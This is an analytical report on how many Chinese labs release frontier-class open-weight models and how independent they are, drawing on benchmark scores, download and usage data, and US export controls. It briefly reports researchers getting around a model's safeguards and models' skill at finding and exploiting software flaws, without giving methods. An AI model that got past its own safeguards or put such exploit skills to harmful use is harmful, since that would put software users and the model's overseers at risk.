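# How many Chinese labs release frontier-class open weights, and how independent they are

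## Open weights, frontier models and why the number of Chinese releasers matters

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be downloaded by anyone. A lab is any company or institute that trains its own large models. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, while the leading US labs, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to them. The current wave of Chinese releases began in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, published R1, a reasoning model so capable for its cost that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history.

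By the end of that year the field had widened. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. They may not amount to that many separate sources of supply, though, because some may be too weak to replace the leaders, and several could stop releasing models at the same time for the same reason.

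### What a download gives that a service does not

A language model converts text into numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers many times to calculate a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training is the long and expensive process of adjusting them until the predictions are good. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) in People's Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. A footnote in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the architecture, which fixes the order of the operations, together make up the entire working model.

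Most people who use AI never handle a model's weights. They type a prompt into an app, or their software sends one through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers run the model and return an answer. The developer keeps control and can refuse a request, change the model overnight, close an account or withdraw the model. A closed model is one that people can use only through the developer's own service or a host the developer has licensed.

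Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose the hardware it runs on. Meinhardt and colleagues describe users ranging from hobbyists to global firms who run and adapt models outside the developer's app and keep their data to themselves. Users can also train the model further, which may add a language or a skill, or remove the refusals that the developer trained in. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so many people use open-weight models through a hosting company. But any host with enough chips can offer the same model, so a customer who loses one host can go to another.

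Nobody can recall released weights, because each user who downloaded them has a complete copy. A lab can delete its download page or put a stricter licence on the next version, but neither step affects existing copies. Nobody knows where all those copies are, since no central source records how far open models have spread. If a lab withholds the weights of a new model, the public doesn't get that model but keeps the models already released.

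Newspapers and companies often call these models open source, though many specialists reserve that term for models whose developers also share the training data and code. Few developers share that much. Some open-weight models also carry licences with commercial limits, as DeepSeek's V3 did in December 2024.

### What the United States has restricted

The US government has twice written export controls for AI models themselves, both times for closed ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. According to the BIS press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), exporters would need a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to a broad set of countries. The threshold was 10²⁶ computational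 operations in training, and the control extended to certain weights that companies abroad had produced on chips made with US technology. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could move such weights without a licence, except to countries under a US arms embargo.

BIS left open weights out of the control, along with any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if that closed model's training had passed the threshold. Presumably this was because stopping the export of a model protects very little if anyone can download a better one. The control would therefore have narrowed each time a lab anywhere, including in China, released an open model stronger than the existing best.

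None of this took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). But the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half. On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in the legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still formally in effect, although nobody enforced it. BIS rescinded it on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation mainly about foreign use of US chips, in which the agency writes that the older rule "has never been enforced".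 The rescission also removed the entry for model weights from the export-control list, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The order of June 2026 was a letter to a single company, Anthropic. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for cyber defence. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg's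 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the department sent the letter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos on 26 June, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos stayed limited to approved organisations. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) quoted a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

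The order's legality remains doubtful, and the dispute depends on the difference between weights and a service. BIS has long held that a company exports software when it lets people abroad download it, but not when they only use it on a US server. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces that position. The Harvard Law Review essay applies the distinction to Fable. It argues that users send prompts and receive replies but never see the weights, so calling the exchange a release of the technology is "a considerable stretch". Commerce could answer that users can still copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

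Despite the legal doubt, the order worked. One letter ended access to two models for every user in the world three days after their launch. Fable returned with a new safety classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which Anthropic reports blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter could have stopped further downloads from Anthropic but little else, and the new classifier would not have applied to copies already downloaded.

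### Why one willing lab is enough

China is a holdout, meaning a country or firm that keeps releasing weights when others restrict or withhold theirs. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 models from five Chinese labs that ranked above the best US open-weight model in user voting on 4 December 2025. The only other non-Chinese model in the top 25 came from the French company Mistral. Chinese labs have continued to release weights since then. In November 2026, People's Daily reported that the Beijing startup Moonshot AI had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the newspaper called the largest open model in the world.

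The open frontier is the capability of the best model anyone has released for download. It does not fall when most labs stop publishing, as long as one capable lab continues. Suppose four labs have each finished a new model, and the models score 60, 58, 57 and 40 on the same test. If all four publish, the best open model scores 60. If the leader holds back, the best scores 58, and few users would notice. The loss is large only if the top three all hold back, which leaves a best score of 40. Withholding therefore keeps a capability out of circulation only if every lab that has it withholds, including labs outside China.

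The June episode is a small example. Anthropic tested other models on the software flaws in the Amazon report. Kimi K2.7, the successor to models whose weights Moonshot had already published, found the same flaws as Fable and could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If the order was meant to keep that ability from foreigners, they could get it from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the test covered only the contents of one report, so it does not show that the two models are equals. When the controls ended, Isaac Harris, who directs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters that there was "still a question mark" over how Washington would handle equally dangerous capabilities from China.

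The same episode also shows a limit to this argument. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Withholding an ability works for as long as no released model matches it. A holdout some months behind the best closed models shortens that period but doesn't eliminate it. The holdout matters less the further behind it falls, so a country whose only remaining releaser was far behind would still count as a holdout but wouldn't supply much of use.

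### Number and independence

The number of labs that could supply weights comparable to the best depends on how close counts as comparable. A lab is frontier-class if its model scores within a stated margin of the best available model on a specified test at a specified date. Using the four scores above, three labs qualify if the margin is three points, and only one qualifies if it is one point.

The choice of measure matters as much as the gap. Combined test scores, such as the Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis, merge a model's results on several tests into one figure, so their reliability depends on the quality of those tests. User votes, which the website Chatbot Arena collects by having people compare models' answers, show what users prefer, but developers can tune a model to please the voters. Download counts from the model-sharing site Hugging Face indicate how widely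 people adopt a model but exclude use elsewhere. A lab may well lead in downloads and still have no model that could replace the strongest one if that model's developer stopped publishing.

The labs' independence affects how likely they are to all stop releasing open weights together. Suppose five labs each have a 50% chance of withholding the weights of their next model. If they decide independently, the chance that all five withhold them is about 3% (0.5^5). If a single event determines all five decisions, the chance is 50%, the same as with one lab. These odds are invented, but they show why the number of labs alone isn't enough to judge how likely open releases are to continue.

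A common cause is a single event that affects several labs at once, such as a government order, a loss of chips, or a change of mind by an investor with stakes in more than one of them. Labs that compete fiercely for customers can still share such a cause. In early summer 2026, Chinese officials held meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The sources did not know whether or when limits would take effect. If they did, and covered open weights, China could have as many capable labs as before but no new frontier-class weights that people abroad could download.

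## Which Chinese labs are at the frontier, and how the count changes with the test

In 2026 six Chinese labs released models that ranked at or near the top among open-weight models on the Intelligence Index. The table lists each lab's strongest open-weight model and its score on version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis launched on 27 October 2026. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

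| Lab and model family | Kind of company | Strongest model with downloadable weights | Weights out | Score on version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Startup in Beijing | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | Startup in Hangzhou | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | By 27 October 2026 | 32 |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM) | Spin-off from Tsinghua University | GLM-5.3 | Between August and 27 October 2026 | 32 |
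| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Maker of consumer electronics and electric cars | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 21 September 2026 | Below 31 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | E-commerce and cloud company | Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion parameters | 13 August 2026 | Probably below 32 |
| MiniMax | Startup listed in Hong Kong | MiniMax-M3 | By 17 June 2026 | Probably below 32 |

The scores of 46 and 32 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), in its announcement of version 5. Xiaomi's upper limit comes from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), where a US model with a score of 31 ranks above MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The October announcement has no figures for Alibaba or MiniMax. It does put the highest score among released weights at 32, and it names only the DeepSeek and Z.ai models at that level, so the other two presumably scored less. Kimi K3.1 Pro had no public weights yet on that day. They appeared on Hugging Face about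 a week later, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. On 3 December the model still led all open-weight models, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

On 21 July, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters (weights), and said it would release the weights soon, according to TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). It released them on 13 August, according to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The files are on the Hugging Face page of Qwen, Alibaba's model team, under Alibaba's own licence. Until then, Alibaba had published the weights of smaller models and offered its largest ones, the Max line, only as a service.

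A lab can release the biggest model without leading on the index. In September, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro outscored both Alibaba's larger Qwen3.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.0 trillion parameters (Artificial Analysis, *MiMo-V2.6-Pro*), while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and took up 1.56 terabytes at release (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). These models use only a small part of their weights for each word fragment they process, about 95 billion parameters in Qwen3.8 and 42 billion in MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

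Meituan, a food-delivery company, often appears in accounts of Chinese AI because of the size of its models, though size is a poor measure of ability. Before Kimi K3 came out, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro were the largest Chinese models, at 1.6 trillion parameters each, according to the Australian newspaper Shepparton News. The newspaper also reported that MiniMax was working on a 2.7-trillion-parameter model for release as early as the third quarter of 2026. If MiniMax kept to that schedule and published the weights, M3 is no longer its strongest open model.

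A longer list would also include StepFun, a startup, and four large internet groups: Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Ant, the payments affiliate of Alibaba. In August 2025 Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, placed none of the five near the front. Tencent's language models came with strict licences and performed no better than models available elsewhere. Baidu had released the weights of one generation, ERNIE 4.5, and the newsletter expressed doubt that more would follow. ByteDance was publishing a wide range of research models but no open flagship. StepFun had switched from closed to open releases and worked mostly on models that handle images, sound and video.

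All five may have published something stronger since, but any of their open models that Artificial Analysis had tested by 27 October also scored 32 or less. StepFun seems the closest to joining the first six. In late October, the default comparison on Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page showed 27 models, and the Chinese developers among them were the six labs in the table and StepFun. However, those models are an editorial selection rather than a ranking.

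### How the count falls as the bar rises

The next table counts the frontier-class Chinese labs on version 5 at three distances from the best closed model. It uses the leader's score of 58 on 27 October and includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, although the model's weights came out eight days later.

| Distance from the best closed model | Lowest score that qualifies | Chinese labs with qualifying weights |
|---|---|---|
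| 10 points | 48 | None |
| 20 points | 38 | Moonshot |
| 30 points | 28 | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and possibly Xiaomi, Alibaba or MiniMax |

The widest distance includes models that few people would call frontier models. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, scored 36 on the same version, four points above the best open weights from DeepSeek and Z.ai, the second-best Chinese labs. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading closed model, scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, where it reasons least before answering, and so also beat both labs. It reached 58 only at its highest setting, at ten times the cost per task.

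Moonshot is the only Chinese lab that qualifies at 20 points, and its gap of at least 12 points is still large. The gap is a minimum because the best closed model has scored at least 58 since 28 October, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on version 5.

Index points have no natural meaning, so any cut-off in points is somewhat arbitrary. A delay in days is easier to interpret, and Raschka calculated it for the main open-weight releases since 2024. For each release, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or passed its score to when the weights became public. He used scores from the Progress Index, a second Artificial Analysis measure that puts language models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews).

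By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level in early September. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest US open-weight model, was 175 days behind on its release on 1 December 2026. That puts the best Chinese and US open models about three months apart.

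A released model's delay grows by one day every day. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, so under a 90-day limit its lab would have qualified in November and failed in December with the same model. Raschka also points out that companies may have had private models at these levels earlier. If so, the delay is longer when measured against the best model in existence than against the best model on sale.

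### The October 2026 change of the index

Four days before version 5 appeared, Kimi K3.1 Pro looked much closer to the frontier. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* on 23 October that it scored 55 on version 4.3, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. He called it the first time that a model due for open release had done so well against the frontier. On version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped to 46. If the frontier includes models within 10 points of the leader, the number of Chinese labs with open weights there would be one on version 4.3, once Moonshot released the weights, and zero on version 5.

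Artificial Analysis combined ten tests in version 4.3 and nine in version 5, which weights four areas equally: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. It dropped three tests and added FrontierCode 2.0, on changes to real software projects, and Terminal-Bench-Science, on scientific research tasks done by typing commands into a computer. It also replaced or revised three others, including CritPt, on research-level physics, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that it replaced with a cleaned-up set of 1,000 called HLE-Diamond.

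Tests with private questions or withheld answers now carry 60% of the weight. Privacy matters because a model trained on internet text may have learned some of a public test's questions and answers, whether or not the developer intended it. A developer can also optimise a model for a public test until the score no longer reflects ability on other tasks.

Most of the 12-point gap can be traced to particular tests using the published results. For each test, the table multiplies the difference between the two models' scores by the test's weight, assuming the index is a simple weighted average.

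| Test and its weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science, 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond, 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0, 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

These four tests, all new or revised in version 5, account for about 11.5 of the 12 points, so the two models must score nearly the same overall on the other five.

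Yang Liang argues in DoNews that private tests removed the points developers had gained by tuning models to public questions. Results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 61% to 52% on the old public version and by 68% to 37% on HLE-Diamond, so the gap more than tripled. Another explanation is that version 5 gives more weight to science, where Kimi is weak. Moonshot's own figures support this. It reported 38.1% for its model on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). A developer has no reason to understate its own model's score, so this weakness looks real.

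Both effects probably contributed. The two science tests alone add more than five points to the gap, and those points can be explained without memorised answers. The sudden drop on HLE-Diamond is harder to explain without them, although the revised questions may also have been harder in ways that hurt Kimi more.

Moonshot's total score is also unusually sensitive to the choice of tests because its recent progress was uneven. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, scored 55 on version 4.3, up from K3's 44. Its result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers coding and other work in a command-line terminal, rose from 13% to 67%. On the old physics test it rose only from 23% to 25%, and on Humanity's Last Exam from 47% to 52%. This kind of training therefore raises the total more on an index with a lot of practical computer work than on one with more physics and biology.

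Two earlier revisions within two months had also each made closed models look further ahead. In August 2026 Kimi K3 scored 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*. On version 4.3, in use by late September, the same two models scored 44 and 50.7, so the gap more than doubled, from 3 points to 6.7. Version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September, removed a science test on which the best models had run out of room to improve, added two tests of office and document work, and gave more weight to withheld test sets "to prevent gaming".

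The change also reordered the Chinese labs. In September, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on version 4.3, the best result of any Chinese model, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which had launched in August. In late October, GLM-5.3 led with 32 on version 5, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored less than 31. Xiaomi lost its lead to an existing model because the tests changed.

### One test can reverse the order

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 14 points higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the index, but DeepSeek leads by 28% to 25.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, the most heavily weighted coding test in version 5 of the index. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, built the test from 132 tasks in open-source projects. Graders judge whether the project's maintainers would accept the model's change, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero.

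The difference of 2.5 percentage points is about three tasks out of 132, which is too small to show that DeepSeek's model is better at programming. But the test doesn't support a large Kimi lead either. Gemini 4 Argon got 25.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 25.2%, so an open-weight model scored slightly higher than two recent closed ones. In November 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot were comparable suppliers of models for repairing existing software, but not for scientific computing. On Terminal-Bench-Science, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 13% and Kimi got 34%, while most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested got less than 10%.

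Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives the most favourable count for China. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the highest of all the models in version 5, including closed ones. By that measure a Chinese lab is frontier-class, however small a gap behind the leader the definition allows. Moonshot's own run gave 65.7% for Kimi and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the two are roughly level and their order depends on who runs the test and how.

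User votes produce yet another order. In September, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open-weight model on the Intelligence Index, which uses fixed tests. At the time, it ranked third among open models in the general chat category of Design Arena, a site where people compare what models create and choose the result they prefer. In the website category, it ranked second among open models and fourth overall, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

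Cost also matters when comparing models, because the index mostly tests them at their highest effort. On version 4.3, an average task cost $0.13 with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $2.11 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Grok 4.7, a closed model from SpaceX with the same score as Xiaomi's, cost $3.74. For the price of one average task with Kimi, a user could run Xiaomi's model about 16 times, on the same problem or on different ones. The weaker Xiaomi model may therefore be the better replacement for a user who was paying for a mid-range model, though its lower cost doesn't make it frontier-class.

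### Cyber abilities and the general score

Governments care more about some abilities than about office work or physics. The best known is finding flaws in software, which helps defenders repair systems and attackers break into them. A count of labs based on a general score may not show how many have released models with that ability.

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a separate Cyber Index on 25 September, which combines three tests of how well AI agents find and fix vulnerabilities. The firm presents it as a measure of defence, although attackers also start by finding vulnerabilities. The index does not test whether a model can carry out a complete attack on a company's network.

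Kimi K3 scored 41% on this index, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 57% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64%, according to Franzen. DeepSeek's score was 89% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's, compared with 70% on version 5 of the general index. The gap between the first and second Chinese lab is therefore smaller in cyber work than a general ranking suggests, and counting only Moonshot as frontier-class would leave out a second source of almost equally capable weights. Moonshot also improved quickly from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, raising its general score on version 4.3 by a quarter and its Cyber Index score by more than half. On one related test, CyberGym-E2E-AA, its score rose from 58% to 95%.

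Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber skills improved even though Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). It isn't clear how much stronger those skills would have been without the cut. One plausible explanation is that skill at finding software flaws develops from general programming skill. The model improved greatly at writing, running and correcting code, and removing examples of hacking would do little to undo that.

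### How the lead changed hands

The earliest broad ranking of Chinese labs dates from August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. Interconnects sorted 19 labs into five tiers by the quality and quantity of their releases, and stressed that it was not ranking raw ability. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team were in the top tier, followed by Moonshot and Z.ai (then generally known as Zhipu) as close competitors. The third tier had six labs, including Tencent, StepFun and MiniMax. The fourth had four labs that were new to open releases or mostly did research, and the remaining five labs received honourable mentions.

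Even then, only four of the 19 labs on the list were in the top two tiers. Several of the others built on models from Alibaba or DeepSeek instead of training their own from scratch, and one, Skywork, was based in Singapore. Stanford's December 2025 count is similar. It lists more than a dozen organisations, but only five labs were ahead of the best US open model in user voting.

DeepSeek had begun to lose its lead by the summer of 2025. Interconnects noted that the company released about one major model a month until May, then slowed, which let other labs catch up. Moonshot's Kimi K2 became a hit that July. In 2026 the leader on the Intelligence Index changed repeatedly. Scores in the table below can be compared within a row but not between rows that use different versions of the index, as most do.

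| Date | Leading open-weight model | Score | A close rival at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 50 | Kimi K2.5, 47 |
| 30 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) and MiMo V2.5 Pro (Xiaomi) | 54 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 52 |
| 17 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 51 | MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 44 |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 60 | GLM-5.3, 60, launched in August |
| 21 September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 46 | Kimi K3, 44 |
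| 27 October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 32 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, below 31 |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 46 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, 32 |

The first row comes from DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5 Scales Up*, which describes Z.ai's model overtaking Moonshot's. Claude Opus 4.6, the best closed model at the time, was only three points ahead of Z.ai's. In April, three labs that had released their models in the same week were within two points of one another, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The best closed model then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 60, so at least three Chinese labs would have counted as frontier-class if the limit were 10 points behind the best closed model. The number of labs near the frontier probably peaked then.

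By June, Z.ai was the sole leader. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) put Z.ai's model seven points above those of MiniMax and DeepSeek and eight above Moonshot's. Scores from different versions of Artificial Analysis' index are not directly comparable. Kimi K2.6 scored 43 in the same announcement, down from 54 in April, because the index had moved to version 4.1.

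Moonshot retook the lead in July with Kimi K3, which came within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GLM-5.3 then matched Kimi K3, though Z.ai had not yet released the model's weights when the score came out. In September Xiaomi moved ahead of both. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, called this a surprising upset. That description is fair, because a year earlier Interconnects had put Xiaomi in its fourth tier and wondered whether the company was serious about competing at the frontier or just publishing research.

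The late October row is partly a product of the new index, as the comparison of Xiaomi and Z.ai showed, and the ranking it records lasted only eight days. Even without that row, Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi each led alone at some point in 2026. Alibaba, which shared the top tier in August 2025, does not appear in the table, though it remained one of the most productive open labs, with models in many sizes. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, for example, scored 20 on version 5, but a small model serves a different purpose from a flagship.

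More labs therefore lead at some point in a year than on any one day. GLM-5.2 led for about 40 days, Kimi K3 for 56 (if its tie with GLM-5.3 counts as a lead), and MiMo-V2.6-Pro for 36 before the index changed. A user who missed the best open model could usually have gotten an equally good one from a different lab within two months.

It is less certain that this will still hold at the end of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 14-point lead over the next Chinese labs is the widest in the table. The model also led Xiaomi's by nine points on version 4.3, more than any earlier leader's margin over its nearest rival, so its lead isn't only an effect of version 5. Z.ai gained 11 points on version 4.1 from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2, and Moonshot gained 11 on version 4.3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Points from different versions are not equivalent, but a rival would probably need a bigger jump than either to draw level, and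 by then Moonshot may have released a better model.

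## Whose weights people download, run and pay for

Moonshot had the highest-scoring open-weight model in November 2026, but people download Alibaba's weights the most, by a wide margin. DeepSeek's models process the most text on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models, while US companies spend most of their open-model money on Moonshot's Kimi. Which lab's withdrawal would affect the most people therefore depends on the kind of use.

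### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, excluding image generators and models that don't produce text. Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand monthly download figures for the main developers up to July 2025. After that, their own program recorded each model's running download total every day.

By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama and 82% of the 1.15 billion for all Chinese models. In February alone, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, compared with 71.2 million for eight other leading developers combined. The launch of Qwen3.5 that month may have widened the gap, but Qwen also had more downloads than eight rivals combined in December.

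About three quarters of these downloads are of small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Six Qwen3 models in that range had 32.9 million downloads in February, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Small models are cheap to run and good enough for many routine jobs.

Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, the size of most flagships, DeepSeek has 47% of downloads. This is the only size class in which Qwen has no clear lead. Much of DeepSeek's share comes from older models. R1, released in January 2025, was still the most downloaded model in the class in May 2026, with 24.8 million downloads. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and one version of Z.ai's GLM-5, both released in early 2026, already had 11.7 million and 7.9 million downloads.

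The raw download counts probably exaggerate the popularity of small models. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download, so an automated software test that fetches a small model a hundred times adds a hundred downloads. A hosting company that fetches a large model once and serves thousands of customers from its own copy adds only one download.

The ATOM count also omits other sites, such as ModelScope in China. People's Daily reported in November 2026 that China's industry ministry puts worldwide downloads of Chinese open models at over 10 billion, almost nine times Lambert and Brand's figure for March. Downloads from Chinese sites may explain part of the difference. Growth since March may also explain part of it, since the Chinese total on Hugging Face had risen twelvefold in the year to March. The newspaper doesn't say how the ministry counted.

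*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs to remove much of the automated traffic. It counted at most one download per user per day, and only during a model's first year, because old software keeps fetching models that hardly anyone still uses. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%, but in Lambert and Brand's running totals Qwen was far ahead of DeepSeek by September 2025.

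The reversal also has causes other than the removal of repeat downloads. Longpre and colleagues included image, sound and video models, and their period covers the rush to download R1. They also list repackagers of other developers' models as separate developers. The largest repackager, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, some of which were presumably of Qwen models.

Qwen's lead is more convincing in adapted versions, which are models that other developers have trained further and published, because repeated automated downloads don't affect that count much. In February 2026, 69% of the new adaptations that Lambert and Brand found on Hugging Face started from a Qwen model.

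### Use on OpenRouter

Download counts don't measure how much people use a model. OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens, or word fragments, that each model processes for its customers. Lambert and Brand obtained its monthly figures for the ten most-used open models. DeepSeek's share of those tokens fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026. Xiaomi had no share until it released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2%. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in August.

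DeepSeek has since recovered. From 30 November to 6 December 2026, its two most-used models processed 42.2% of all tokens on OpenRouter, which also hosts closed models, according to *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (刘, 2026) on the Chinese business news site Yicai. One of them, V4.1 Flash 1017, processed 85.9 trillion tokens, more than the next nine models in the ranking combined.

Apart from DeepSeek, the labs with the most-used models change often. In July 2026 the five most-used models all had open weights and came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. In the second week of October the top five developers were DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent, according to Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. By early December Moonshot and MiniMax were in the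 top ten, and Xiaomi and StepFun had dropped out. Tencent's Hy4 Flash, launched on 16 November, was second by the end of the month, according to 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍*.

Token counts give a lot of weight to a few heavy users. AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, account for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, and an agent may reread the same files many times. When 刘 counts requests instead, DeepSeek's share falls to 30.6%, ahead of OpenAI's 21.4% and Google's 17.6%.

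OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Its figures exclude traffic that goes directly to a developer's own service, to a cloud company or to a private copy of a model, as 刘 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use its data because its selection of models and its customers are limited and the figures favour models with no API elsewhere. The platform processed 235 trillion tokens in the first week of December, less than half the 500 trillion that People's Daily reports China alone uses in a day.

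OpenRouter is therefore a poor guide to any lab's share of world use. It does show how quickly developers switch models when they can do so without opening a new account. Xiaomi's rise there suggests that many switch within weeks.

### Spending

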